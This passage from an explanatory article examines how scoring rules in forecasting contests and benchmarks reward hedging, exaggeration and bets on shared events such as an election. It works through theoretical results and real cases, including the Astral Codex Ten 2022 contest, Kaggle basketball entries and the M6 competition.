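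The fixed bar is a simplification. Rivals in a contest answer the same questions, so a run of likely events improves everyone's score at once, and rank depends on the gap between forecasters. MacKay shows that if a rival reports q, the forecaster's expected lead on a question is (q − p)² − (r − p)², with a standard deviation of 2|r − q|√(p(1 − p)). The lead varies more when the two reports are further apart and not at all when they are the same. A forecaster who is behind therefore needs to differ from the leader, which can mean reporting something less extreme if the leader already says 95%.

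These formulas assume that the questions are independent, unlike questions that all depend on one election.

### When everyone in a large field plays to win

If many forecasters reason this way, each one's best report depends on what the others report. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues analyse this situation in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026). In their model, all forecasters have the same information and beliefs, and each cares only about winning. The paper looks for an equilibrium, a set of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own.

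Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event is 80% likely. In equilibrium, eight report 100% and two report 0%. The eight share the win if the event happens, so each has a 0.8/8 = 10% chance of winning. The other two share it if the event doesn't happen, so each also has a 0.2/2 = 10% chance. Switching from 100% to 0% would lower a forecaster's chance to 0.2/3, or about 7%. Someone who honestly reported 80% would never win, because some rival's forecast would always be exactly right.

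Frongillo and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for several questions if there are enough forecasters. Every forecaster reports only 0% or 100%, and the share who bet on each combination of outcomes is close to its actual probability. The average report is therefore informative even though the winner's is not. In the example, the average is 80%, while the winner is one of the forecasters who happened to bet on the correct outcome.

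The ten forecasters need a way to decide who reports what. If they choose independently, in one equilibrium each reports 100% with a probability of about 83%, slightly more than the event's actual chance. If they all believed the event's chance was 90% or more, all ten would report 100%.

The proof requires more than 1/p₀ forecasters, where p₀ is the probability of the least likely combination of outcomes. For ten independent coin tosses, that is more than 1,024 forecasters, and for twenty it is more than a million. Few contests with many independent questions have nearly that many. If a single event settled every question, only two combinations would be possible, and a small field would be enough.

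Smaller fields are still an open question, though Frongillo and colleagues suspect that forecasters in them may do better with less extreme reports. Honest reporting can even be stable in a very small field. If two forecasters both believe 50% and both say so, neither can improve on an even chance of winning by reporting something else.

### Why a strong favourite should hedge

A forecaster who expects to win comfortably has the opposite problem, since the main threat is an unlucky run. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues study this case in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024). Under the usual contest rule, which they call Simple Max, the entrant with the best total score wins. They compare a favourite to a basketball team that runs down the clock to protect a lead, while the trailing team attempts more long shots.

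In their main setting, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and the rivals know nothing, so the rivals' honest answer is always 50%. Suppose there are 32 independent questions, and on each the informed forecaster knows which of the two outcomes is 90% likely. Call it a hit when the likelier outcome occurs. Rivals who always answer 50% get a total penalty of exactly 8. An honest forecaster with k hits gets

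0.01k + 0.81(32 − k) = 25.92 − 0.8k,

which is below 8 only with at least 23 hits. If the same forecaster hedges and reports 70% for the likelier outcome, the total is 15.68 − 0.4k, and 20 hits are enough.

| Report for the likelier outcome | Hits needed to win | Chance of not winning | Expected penalty per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23 | 0.081% | 0.090 |
| 87% | 22 | 0.017% | 0.091 |
| 70% | 20 | 0.0006% | 0.130 |
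| 51% | 17 | 0.000001% | 0.242 |

Hedging to 70% raises the win probability from 99.92% to 99.9994%, a gain of only 0.08 percentage points. The forecaster would fail to win about once in 180,000 contests instead of once in 1,200, but the risk was already negligible.

Hedging to 70% is worthwhile only for a forecaster who cares about almost nothing except winning. In the model above, where the reward mixes the average score per question with a bonus for winning, the bonus must make up more than 98% of the reward. A slight hedge to 87% lowers the average score much less and is worthwhile from about 59%. By comparison, a bonus share of 2% was enough to justify misreporting for the forecaster at 80% who wanted to overtake a rival at 90%. In these examples, someone who is behind has a much stronger reason to misreport than someone who is far ahead.

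Against rivals who always answer 50%, the safest report would be 51%, since it wins with any majority of hits. Monroe and colleagues use 70%, halfway between the informed forecaster's belief and the rivals', so that the hedge still works if the rivals' reports differ slightly from 50%. In their proof, the hedged forecast beats every rival if at least 70% of the questions are hits. If fewer are, it scores better than the honest forecast would have. The hedged forecast therefore wins every contest the honest one would have won, plus some it would have lost.

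So the contest has no equilibrium in which everyone reports something close to their beliefs, however many questions there are, because the informed forecaster would always want to change their reports. How close counts as "close" depends on the belief and the number of questions. Monroe and colleagues give the example of 32 questions, a 90% belief and reports typically within 4 points of the forecasters' beliefs, but this example does not meet the conditions of their theorem. With a 90% belief, the conditions hold only when there are at least about 2,300 questions, and the permitted distance approaches 4.2 points as the contest gets longer. The counts of 23 and 20 hits don't depend on the theorem, because they assume that the rivals answer exactly 50%.

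The proof shows that honest reporting is not stable, but it doesn't establish what the forecasters would do instead. Monroe and colleagues worked this out only for very short contests. With one question and one rival, the informed forecaster should report 100% for the likelier outcome, and the rival should toss a coin to choose between 0% and 100%. If the likelier outcome has a 90% chance, the informed forecaster wins 70% of the time and the rival wins 30%. An honest rival, reporting 50%, would have won only 10% of the time. The better forecaster can't build a safe lead in one question, so they have no lead to protect by hedging.

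Even with only two questions, the best strategy is complicated. Suppose the informed forecaster knows that one outcome of each question is 60% likely. In the equilibrium that Monroe and colleagues found, this forecaster never reports 60%. About 38% of the time, they answer 50% on both questions. Otherwise, they pick one question at random, claim certainty on it, and answer 50% on the other. Nobody has yet found the equilibrium for three or more questions, even in this simple setting.

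### Is honesty best in the long run?

Aldous says at the end of his paper that under the usual scoring, a forecaster who only wants to win should not report truthfully. Earlier in the paper, he wrote that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'", but he was referring to a forecaster's expected score, while explaining why squared error is a sensible way to score forecasts. Many contest organizers assume that forecasters have little to gain from misreporting if there are enough questions. Monroe and colleagues call this belief folklore and attribute it to Aldous's remark about honesty.

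Misreporting at random becomes a worse way to win a two-person contest as the number of questions grows. On fair coin tosses, a forecaster who randomly answers 40% or 60% has about a 15% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, but by MacKay's estimate only about a 2% chance over 400.

But a longer contest also separates the good forecasters from the bad, which gives both groups a reason to misreport. The leader can protect the lead by hedging, and those behind have no hope of winning with honest forecasts. The number of questions matters less than whether the forecasters still think the contest is close.

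Monroe and colleagues prove that honesty is nearly the best strategy for two forecasters in a close contest. When many other questions are still undecided, a forecaster's chance of winning rises almost linearly with their score on any one question. A proper score encourages honesty when the reward is linear in the score.

The argument can be made exact. Suppose that, as the score on one question varies, the win probability stays within ε of a straight line with slope β. Moving the report from the belief p to r costs β(r − p)² in win probability along the line. The departures from the line can add at most 2ε. A misreport can therefore pay only if

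|r − p| ≤ √(2ε/β).

As the number of questions n grows, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n and β in proportion to 1/√n. The largest worthwhile misreport therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many questions.

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The gap between the two scores must vary smoothly enough that ties are practically impossible.
- Each question must add some uncertainty to the gap, and the total gap must have a standard deviation above 4.
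- Each forecaster must believe the contest is competitive, which means a win probability of very roughly 20% to 80%, whatever they report.

Monroe and colleagues call such conditions reasonable for real contests, but they can be hard to meet at the same time. By MacKay's formula, if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 10 points, the standard deviation of the gap between their total scores reaches 4 only after about 1,600 questions. By then, even a modest difference in skill may have decided the contest.

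For instance, suppose one forecaster's probabilities are typically off by 10 points and the other's by 15, with independent errors. In Aldous's simulations, the better of two such forecasters won 78% of 100-question contests, which is still competitive. The standard deviation would reach 4 only with about 500 questions, and the better forecaster would then be about 94% likely to win, which is too lopsided for the theorem. So if both forecasters know about this difference in skill, the theorem does not apply to them at any contest length.

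The theorem also covers only two forecasters. In a larger field, each one has to beat the best of the others, and the best of many scores is usually better than anyone's expected score. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect equally good forecasters to exaggerate when there are more than two of them. The table for 100 questions shows why, since its honest forecaster knew every true probability but had only a 1.5% chance of reaching the winning total.

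### Whether the best forecaster still wins

A contest can identify the best forecaster even if it fails to collect honest probabilities. The clearest case is when a strong favourite hedges. In the example with 32 questions, the favourite forecasts 70% for events they know to be 90% likely, but as the best forecaster they are nearly certain to win whether they hedge or report honestly.

Monroe and colleagues conjecture that, more generally, there is an equilibrium under the usual rule in which the best forecaster wins with high probability, provided there are enough questions. The number of questions required would grow only with the logarithm of the number of entrants, so a contest with a million entrants would need about twice as many questions as one with a thousand, other things being equal.

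They have not proved this, and "enough questions" could mean a great many. The number needed would grow as the best forecaster's lead shrank, and it would be large if the leaders were nearly equal. Even without strategic play, the best forecasters never won when Aldous simulated 100-question tournaments among forecasters whose accuracy ranged from perfect to poor.

The conjecture also assumes that each forecaster's skill is fixed. Monroe and colleagues acknowledge that contestants may spend time on strategy instead of improving their forecasts. In that case, the usual rule might still pick the best forecaster in the field, but that person's forecasts would be worse than they could have been.

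## Many questions that depend on one event

An exaggerating forecaster needs luck on many unrelated events when questions are independent, but a single lucky guess can be enough when they all depend on one event. The size of the advantage depends on the rivals, the odds of the shared event, and how strongly the answers depend on it.

### The hidden coin

Paleka and colleagues use a toy model to isolate the effect. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. Forecasters must then predict a long series of further flips before seeing any of them. Each later flip has a 2/3 chance of heads if the hidden coin landed heads, and a 1/3 chance if it landed tails. Given the hidden result, the later flips are independent.

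Nobody knows the hidden result, so the probability of heads on any flip is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/2. A calibrated forecaster always reports 1/2. A second forecaster bets that the hidden coin landed heads and always reports 2/3, and a third bets on tails and always reports 1/3.

If a bet on the hidden coin is right, the expected Brier score per flip is 2/3 × (1/3)² + 1/3 × (2/3)² = 0.222. If it is wrong, the expected score is 1/3 × (1/3)² + 2/3 × (2/3)² = 0.333.

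| Forecast | Brier, bet right | Brier, bet wrong | Brier, average | Log, bet right | Log, bet wrong | Log, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed (2/3 or 1/3) | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 | −0.637 | −0.868 | −0.752 |
| Calibrated (1/2) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Averaged over both ways the hidden coin could land, the calibrated forecaster has the better expected score under both rules, because both are proper. But whichever way the coin landed, one of the committed forecasters has a better expected score than the calibrated one, and with enough flips that forecaster will almost certainly win.

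### A contest of 100 flips

Paleka and colleagues stop at the expected scores, but the chances of winning are easy to work out. The formula for the expected Brier score also gives the actual average once the share of heads, h, replaces the probability. A forecaster who always reports r scores

h(1 − h) + (r − h)².

The first term is the same for everyone, so the forecaster whose report is closest to the actual share of heads wins. A report of 1/2 is closest when that share is between 41.7%, the midpoint of 1/3 and 1/2, and 58.3%, the midpoint of 1/2 and 2/3. In a contest of 100 flips, the calibrated forecaster therefore wins only if 42 to 58 flips land heads.

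That rarely happens, because the hidden coin makes the expected number of heads either 67 or 33. The calibrated forecaster wins about 4% of the time and each committed forecaster about 48%. The logarithmic score gives the same result, since a report of 2/3 beats a report of 1/2 under either rule when there are at least 59 heads.

If there is no hidden coin and all 100 flips are fair and independent, the three forecasters give the same reports and have the same expected scores as before. But the calibrated forecaster now wins about 91% of the time, because that is how often the number of heads falls between 42 and 58. Each flip on its own has the same probability of heads in both cases, so the dependence between flips accounts for the whole difference between this 91% and the 4% with the hidden coin.

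### How threshold accuracy treats a forecast of 50%

Under threshold accuracy, a committed forecaster expects to get 2/3 of the flips right if the bet is right and 1/3 if it is wrong. The average is 1/2, the same as for guessing. The calibrated forecaster's result depends on how the organizers count a forecast of exactly 50%, which is on neither side of the threshold.

- If 50% counts as a prediction of heads, the calibrated forecaster always ties with the one who bet on heads. They each win about 25% of the time if the organizers break ties by lot, and the one who bet on tails wins about 50%.
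- If 50% counts as half right, the calibrated forecaster always scores 50%. One of the others does better unless there are exactly 50 heads, which happens about once in 4,500 contests.
- If 50% counts as wrong, the calibrated forecaster scores zero.

Paleka and colleagues define accuracy in the first way, counting any probability of at least 50% as Yes. A calibrated forecaster could avoid the problem by reporting 49.9% or 50.1%, but the choice between them would be arbitrary and could decide the contest.

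### The number and quality of rivals

Betting on a fair hidden coin does not help against one calibrated rival. A forecaster who reports 2/3 needs at least 59 heads to win, which happens about 48% of the time. Reporting 1/2 would produce a tie, and so a 50% chance of winning. A slight lean, such as 51%, wins whenever there are at least 51 heads, which is just under half the time. This fits Monroe and colleagues' finding that two well-matched forecasters have little reason to misreport, although their proof assumes independent events.

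If ten forecasters all report 1/2, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them switches to 2/3, that forecaster's chance rises to 48%, and the other nine are left with about 6% each. With n forecasters, being the only one to switch raises a forecaster's chance from 1/n to about 1/2, so switching helps whenever there are at least three forecasters.

These numbers assume that the honest rivals give identical forecasts. Real rivals differ, and the luckiest of Aldous's 300 contestants would have a total penalty of around 23 over 100 coin tosses. If a forecaster's bet on the hidden coin is right, their expected total is 22.2, so they would still finish first more often than not, a far better chance than 1 in 300.

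Betting on the hidden coin can help a weaker forecaster even against a single rival. Someone who reports 40% or 60% at random has only about a 15% chance of beating a rival who always reports 1/2 over 100 flips. If they instead bet on the hidden coin, and their reports scatter by 10 points around 2/3, their chance rises to about 40%. The bet makes the result depend mostly on luck rather than on skill, where they would probably lose.

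### Uneven odds and crowded bets

Suppose the hidden coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. The honest report for each flip is then 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 56.7%. A forecaster who reports 2/3 against one honest rival now needs at least 62 heads to win, which happens 60% of the time. A forecaster who backs tails by reporting 1/3 wins 30% of the time. So backing the more likely side helps even in a two-person contest, although betting on a fair coin did not.

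Shifting the forecast only slightly towards heads wins even more often. A forecaster who reports 57% beats an honest rival who reports 56.7% whenever there are at least 57 heads, which happens 69% of the time, and has a negligibly worse expected score. A larger shift becomes useful when other forecasters also lean towards heads, because a forecaster who reports 57% will usually lose to someone who reports 2/3.

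Forecasters who make the same bet share the gain. If the coin has a 70% chance of heads and everyone else reports honestly, two forecasters who both report 2/3 each win about 30% of the time, and three each win about 20%. A third bettor would do better to back tails alone and win 30% of the time. Sempere and Lawsen describe this incentive in contests with a single prize, where a forecaster may want to predict a surprising scenario because if the most likely one happens, everyone else will have predicted it too.

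Forecasters gain nothing from betting if they all do it. In the example of the fair hidden coin, if five of ten forecasters report 2/3 and the other five report 1/3, each wins about 10% of the time, just as if all ten had honestly reported 1/2. But one who goes back to reporting 1/2 wins only about 4% of the time. The bettors could still try to beat others on their own side by reporting slightly different numbers. None of the individual forecasts the organizers receive reflects what anyone believes.

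### How strongly the answers depend on the event

In the toy model, the hidden coin has little influence on any one flip. The correlation between two flips is only 0.11, on a scale where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they always match. In general, if the hidden coin moves the chance of heads to ½ + d or ½ − d, the correlation is 4d², and committing worsens the expected Brier score by d² per question. The next table shows a contest of 100 flips between a calibrated forecaster and two who commit to opposite sides.

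| Chance of heads, depending on the hidden coin | Correlation between two flips | Expected Brier cost of committing | Calibrated forecaster wins | Each committed forecaster wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% or 45% | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 24% | 38% |
| 60% or 40% | 0.04 | 0.010 | 15% | 42% |
| 67% or 33% | 0.11 | 0.028 | 4% | 48% |
| 80% or 20% | 0.36 | 0.090 | Under 0.1% | 50% |
| 100% or 0% | 1 | 0.250 | 0% | 50% |

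Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in practice, gives the committed forecasters an advantage that grows with the number of questions. The calibrated forecaster wins only if luck moves the share of heads by more than d/2 towards the middle, and the standard deviation of that share is √((¼ − d²)/N) for N questions. When d is 5 percentage points, the calibrated forecaster's chance of winning falls from 24% with 100 questions to about 6% with 1,000.

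### Betting on the event without claiming certainty

A forecaster can assume the hidden coin landed heads and still be unsure about every flip. That forecaster would report 2/3 for each flip, which is the right probability if the hidden coin did land heads. Reporting 100% would mean also betting that every flip will land heads.

The next table shows how one forecaster fares with different reports in a contest of 100 flips in which all the rivals report 1/2.

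| Report on every flip | Heads needed (Brier) | Chance of winning (Brier) | Heads needed (logarithmic) | Chance of winning (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53 | 50% | 53 | 50% |
| 67% | 59 | 48% | 59 | 48% |
| 75% | 63 | 41% | 64 | 38% |
| 85% | 68 | 22% | 70 | 14% |
| 95% | 73 | 5% | 79 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 76 | 1.4% | 100 | Practically 0% |

Both scores penalize reports well above 2/3, and the logarithmic score penalizes them more. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who reports 100% for heads receives an infinite penalty at the first tail. Even if the hidden coin gave each flip a 95% chance of landing its way, a forecaster who reported 100% for the right side would receive that penalty in more than 99% of 100-flip contests. Reports of 0% and 100% make sense under this score only if the shared event completely determines the answers.

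The logarithmic score therefore discourages forecasters from claiming certainty, but not from betting on one outcome. An organizer who looks only for forecasts near 0% or 100% would miss a forecaster who reports 67% a hundred times, even though that forecaster is more likely to win than one who reports 95%.

Reporting 55% does slightly better than reporting 67% here only because all the rivals report 50%. If another forecaster reports 67%, the forecaster who reports 55% wins only if there are 53 to 60 heads.

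### The election as a hidden coin

In the election example, the hidden coin is the result of the 2024 presidential election, and the honest forecast is the average over both results, weighted by their probabilities. For the question about student loan payments, a forecaster might think that collections have an 80% chance of resuming under a Republican president and a 40% chance under a Democratic one (illustrative numbers). With the election at even odds, the honest forecast is ½ × 80% + ½ × 40% = 60%. A forecaster who assumes a Republican win reports 80%, and one who assumes a Democratic win reports 40%. If the restart of collections in May 2025 counts as a Yes, the penalties for the 60%, 80% and 40% forecasts are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.36, respectively.

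A single question has little effect on the ranking, so suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, of which 45 depend on the election. Thirty are like the loan question. The other 15 are about policies that Democrats favour, and each has a 20% chance of a Yes under a Republican and 60% under a Democrat. The honest forecasts are 60% for the first group and 40% for the second. Everyone gives the same answers to the 55 unrelated questions, so those don't affect the ranking.

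| Strategy | Brier per election question, Republican win | Brier per election question, Democratic win | Average | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over both results | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 7% |
| Assume a Republican win | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 47% |
| Assume a Democratic win | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 46% |

The chances of winning apply to a contest with one forecaster of each kind, where the answers are independent once the election result is known. The honest forecaster has the best average score but wins about one contest in fourteen. Over the whole benchmark, betting worsens the expected score by only 0.018 per question, because it affects 45 of the 100 questions.

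Each party is equally likely to win, but the two bets are not quite equal. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who wants a very good score might bet on the result that would make the other answers easier to predict. In this example, that result is a Republican win, which gives each answer an 80% chance of going one way, compared with 60% after a Democratic win. The choice of bet has only a small effect on the chance of finishing first, but a large effect on the score. A correct Republican bet has an expected score of 0.16 on the election questions, and a correct Democratic bet 0.24. A developer hoping to announce a record score would therefore have a reason to prefer the Republican bet.

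A forecaster who knows more about the election would be right to move towards one side. If they have a well-founded 90% belief in a Republican win, their honest forecast on the loan question is 76%, close to the 80% of someone who guessed. We cannot reliably tell the two apart by their scores on this benchmark, since both did well for the same reason. Their past records on elections are unlikely to help either. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to have shown much skill at forecasting them.

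### Why more questions about the same event do not help

When questions are independent, a longer contest usually makes a gamble less likely to succeed. Sempere and Lawsen simulated tournaments in which a forecaster who knew the true distributions faced 30 rivals on questions with numerical answers. With five questions, distorting the forecasts on two of them raised that forecaster's chance of a top-three place from 13.5% to 17.3%. Beyond about ten questions, the incentive to distort any one forecast was much weaker.

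In the hidden-coin contest, adding flips instead hurts the calibrated forecaster, who wins 14% of the time with 10 flips, 4% with 100 and less than 0.1% with 400. Each new flip gives more evidence about which way the hidden coin landed, so the forecaster who guessed correctly is more likely to finish first, even though the flips don't show whether that forecaster had any reason for the guess.

Witkowski and colleagues prove an impossibility result for the extreme case, in which all the questions are about the same event and so have the same answer. Suppose one forecaster reports 40% on every question and another reports 60%. Either could be right about the event's true probability. An organizer wants a rule that picks the better forecaster at least 70% of the time, whichever one is right.

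Let a be the probability that the rule picks the 40% forecaster if the event happens, and b the probability that it does so if the event does not happen. If the true probability is 40%, the 40% forecaster is the better one, so the rule must satisfy

0.4a + 0.6b ≥ 0.7.

If the true probability is 60%, the rule must pick that forecaster no more than 30% of the time:

0.6a + 0.4b ≤ 0.3.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.2(b − a) ≥ 0.4, so b − a would have to be at least 2, which is impossible because a and b are probabilities. The same algebra shows that no rule can guarantee more than 60% in this example. The organizer could achieve 60% with a single question by picking whoever was closer to the outcome, so asking a thousand copies of the question would not improve the guarantee.

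The result applies to every contest rule, including randomized ones, even if both forecasters are honest. A better rule might remove the incentive to gamble, but it could not provide information about skill that the outcomes don't contain.

The hidden coin is less extreme, because the flips differ and can show who is better at predicting them individually. But together they still provide only one observation of the hidden coin. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) discusses a nearly identical model in which the chance of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4. It says that a perfect forecaster who reports 1/2 "will always look worse" than two competitors who commit to opposite sides. "Always" is too strong for a short contest, since the perfect forecaster still wins 22% of the time with 10 flips, though only about 0.3% of the time with 100.

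Frongillo and colleagues use the example to show that a benchmark can have plenty of randomness but very few underlying events. They contrast it with questions that fall into blocks, where all the questions in a block have the same answer but different blocks are independent. A benchmark with m questions in blocks of b then has only m/b independent events, so 1,000 questions in blocks of 100 would give an organizer as much information as ten independent questions.

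Real questions don't divide so neatly, so Frongillo and colleagues measure dependence with two numbers. The first is the size of the group of questions that can strongly affect a given question's probability. The second is the most that the answers to all questions outside the group can change that probability. In US local elections, for example, the races in one state might form a group, because a ballot measure there can affect turnout in all of them. National factors, such as the presidential candidates, would shift the odds everywhere by a smaller amount.

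Adding questions about different events makes it harder to win by betting on every event. Under the Brier score, a bet on a hidden fair coin gains d² per question if it is right and loses 3d² if it is wrong. If a forecaster bets on several such coins, each affecting the same number of questions, more than three-quarters of the bets must be right for the forecaster to expect a lead over an honest rival. With ten coins, at least eight bets must be right, which has a probability of about 5%.

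But the forecaster could also bet on one coin and answer honestly on the rest. Suppose each of ten hidden coins affects ten of the 100 flips, and nine rivals report 1/2 on every flip. A forecaster who reports 2/3 on one group of ten wins whenever at least six of those flips land heads, which is 43% of the time. The forecaster still has an incentive to bet, but a correct bet now gives an expected lead of only 0.3 points in the total penalty, compared with 2.8 when one coin affected all 100 flips. A rival with a modest advantage in skill could overcome that smaller lead. Testing forecasters over several separate periods has the same effect if a different event dominates each period.

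## How contestants have played for first place and how much they gained

Some contestants have said they distorted their forecasts to win, and a few of them won. It is much harder to tell how many others tried this and failed, or how much of the winners' success came from strategy rather than skill or luck.

### A bet on the invasion of Ukraine

In January 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander and two colleagues asked 508 people for probabilities on 71 yes-or-no questions about the year ahead, including whether Russia would invade Ukraine and whether the Dow Jones index would end the year above 35,000. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) gives the results. The organizers used a logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so lower was better. Anyone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 40.2. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, scored 25.7.

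Kupyn thought other entrants underrated the chance of a Russian invasion. He also expected an invasion to push inflation and asset prices, including cryptocurrency prices, far from what most people predicted. He therefore gave higher probabilities on these questions than he would have given each one in isolation. He wrote that his forecasts would probably have been much worse than the average entrant's if Russia had not invaded. He accepted that risk because "last place was no worse than second".

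This is a bet on a shared event, like the bet on the election, but Kupyn also thought the other contestants underestimated the chance of an invasion. If he was right, part of his lead came from good judgement, but one contest isn't enough to tell how much.

Kupyn estimated his chance of winning as the probability that a set of predictions would prove accurate, divided by the number of rivals with similar predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 40% chance, and 20 entrants lean towards it while 400 lean against it. Joining the 20 gives a chance of winning of about 0.4/20, or 2%, compared with about 0.6/400, or 0.15%, for joining the 400. By this rule, backing the less likely outcome makes winning about 13 times as likely. The rule is rough because entrants who agree about the invasion still differ on other questions.

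The entrant in eighth place, Zach Stein-Perlman, also distorted his answers on purpose. According to the entry form, giving dishonest predictions had no strategic advantage. Stein-Perlman wrote in the pseudonym field that this was "totally false". He explained that he cared only about his chance of doing very well, and that he was "just being overconfident". Other leading entrants gave more ordinary explanations. One who tied for third said he had put more weight than most on "business as usual".

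### Two entries in a basketball contest

Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, runs an annual contest on the US college basketball tournament. Entrants give a probability for every possible pairing of colleges, and the score is the average logarithmic penalty over the games played. The winners of the first contest described their method in *Building an NCAA mens basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014). That year 248 teams submitted 433 entries for a top prize of $15,000. Each team could submit up to two entries, and only the better one counted.

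The winners used both entries to forecast as well as they could. They combined a model based on betting odds with one based on team statistics, in different proportions for each entry. The better entry scored 0.530, and the other scored 0.541, which would have come fourth.

A team can also use two entries to make an extreme forecast without risking its final score. Suppose the entries are identical except for one first-round game between evenly matched teams, which one entry puts at 100% and the other at 0%. One entry must be right, and the other gets an infinite penalty but doesn't count. On that game, the right entry beats an honest forecast of 50% by ln 2, or 0.693, which is 0.011 when averaged over 63 games. In 2014, this would have been almost the whole gap between first place and fourth.

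The 2014 winners also simulated the tournament 10,000 times with everyone's actual entries to estimate how much luck they had needed. If the probabilities in their winning entry had been exactly right, it would have come first in only 12% of the simulations, so even a forecaster who knows and submits the true probabilities should expect to lose this contest most of the time. If the median forecasts of the top ten entries had been right instead, each of the team's two entries would have won about 2% of the time, so the second entry nearly doubled the team's chance.

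Arfa (2015), who came 79th of 341 teams the following year, concluded that he should "Gamble more", meaning adjust the predictions for a few games by hand. According to his slides, most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done this. He scored 0.480, and the winner scored 0.439. To close that gap by predicting evenly matched games with certainty, he would have needed to get four right. The chance of that was 1 in 16, and one wrong prediction would have put him at the bottom of the ranking.

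Andrew Landgraf, a statistician, took a more systematic approach and won in 2017 against more than 440 competitors. In a Kaggle interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, he said that he modelled each team's chance of winning each basketball game, then modelled what his competitors were likely to submit, and finally searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five, the places that won prizes.

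Monroe and colleagues cite the same interview as evidence that winners in real contests have "repeatedly reported more extreme probabilities". The description Witkowski and colleagues quote doesn't show this, because the best submission against a modelled field could be more extreme than Landgraf's beliefs on some games and less extreme on others.

In *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, an article by his employer, Battelle, Landgraf put his chance of a top-three place in the 2018 contest at about 4%. An entrant picked at random would have had a chance of about 0.7% if the field was about the same size as the year before. He therefore expected a roughly sixfold advantage, but this reflects both the quality of his basketball model and the effect of his strategy.

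*Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (LaRock, 2026) reports that the contest has since grown to 3,485 entries, which makes honest forecasts even less likely to win.

### Climbing and protecting a rank

In the M6 competition, which ran from March 2022 to February 2023, entrants forecast how 100 stocks and funds would perform relative to each other. They also invested in the same assets and could change their portfolios every four weeks. The organizers ranked the portfolios by risk-adjusted return, the return divided by a measure of how much it fluctuates. A combined ranking averaged each entrant's places in forecasting and investment. Filip Staněk, an economist, won the combined ranking by coming fourth in forecasting and sixth in investment. The University of Nicosia lists his prize as $32,000.

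Staněk (2024), in *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios*, explains that he submitted his model's forecasts almost unaltered. The model was little help in choosing investments because it mostly predicted how much prices would move, not in which direction, so in that part he aimed for a high rank.

Most entrants held mainly long positions, which gain when prices rise. Short positions gain when prices fall, so a portfolio of them tends to do well when most rivals do badly. Staněk began with four rounds of long positions only, then shorted 10 of the 100 assets for three rounds. By the eighth round his combined ranking was slipping, and he shorted all 100. Prices mostly fell over the next four weeks, and he rose sharply. For the last four rounds he went back to long positions only, so that his returns would move with those of anyone who might overtake him.

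Staněk attributes his result mainly to chance. Given his place in forecasting, he needed to finish in the top 20 in investment to win the combined ranking. He estimates that the best use of his strategy raises the chance of this from 12% to at most 19%.

In a second article, *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024), Staněk simulated a simplified contest with 163 teams, the number that took part in M6 for the whole year. One team used each of the strategies below in turn, while the others chose their positions at random, with slightly more long positions than short ones.

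| Strategy | Average risk-adjusted return | Chance of first place | Chance of a top-20 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions, like the rivals | 2.96 | 0.6% | 12.3% |
| Equal long positions in every asset | 6.37 | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Real skill, earning almost double the market return | 11.76 | 1.5% | 26.9% |
| Playing for first place | −6.78 | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| Playing for the top 20 | −2.69 | 0.5% | 14.4% |

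A team that played for first place won slightly more often than one with real skill, but it lost money on average and was disproportionately likely to finish near the bottom. Playing for the top 20 helped much less. When Staněk repeated the exercise with the actual prices and portfolios from M6, playing for first place raised the chance of winning from 0.6% to 5.9%. However, returns that year were below their long-run average, which probably made short positions look better than they usually are.

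The real portfolios fit this pattern. Over the whole year, 10.8% of the teams with a below-median share of long positions finished in the top ten, compared with 1.3% of the others. Teams with many short positions were also common at the bottom of the ranking. These teams may not have been gambling on rank, because a team that expected prices to fall would have held the same positions. The spread of returns was also consistent with all teams having equal skill (p = 0.93), so the results don't show that the best teams were more skilled.

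MacKay protected a lead in a similar way in a University of York contest on the 2010 football World Cup. He was ahead with a few games left, and his head of department was second. To make sure of winning, MacKay submitted much more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, and noticed that they were almost the same as the bookmakers'. It turned out that his rival had been copying the bookmakers' odds throughout, so their forecasts were nearly identical and the rival had almost no way to catch up.

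Professional investors also respond to their rank. Staněk cites a 1996 study by Brown and colleagues, in which fund managers paid for relative performance tended to choose more volatile portfolios in the second half of the year if they were behind at midyear than if they were ahead. In laboratory contests, those who were behind preferred assets with a small chance of a large gain, and leaders preferred the reverse. Nieken and Sliwka found in 2010 that choices also depend on whether the available investments move together. A challenger wants to differ from the leader, while the leader wants to copy the challenger, as Staněk and MacKay both did.

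### Simulated contests

Simulations can compare honest and distorted forecasts directly because the researcher knows the true probabilities. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulated contest with five numerical questions and 31 entrants, someone who knew the true distributions and reported them honestly had a 13.5% chance of finishing in the top three. Distorting one forecast raised that chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. If skill made no difference, each entrant would have a 9.7% chance, so knowing the true distributions added about 3.8 percentage points and the best distortion added about 3.8 more.

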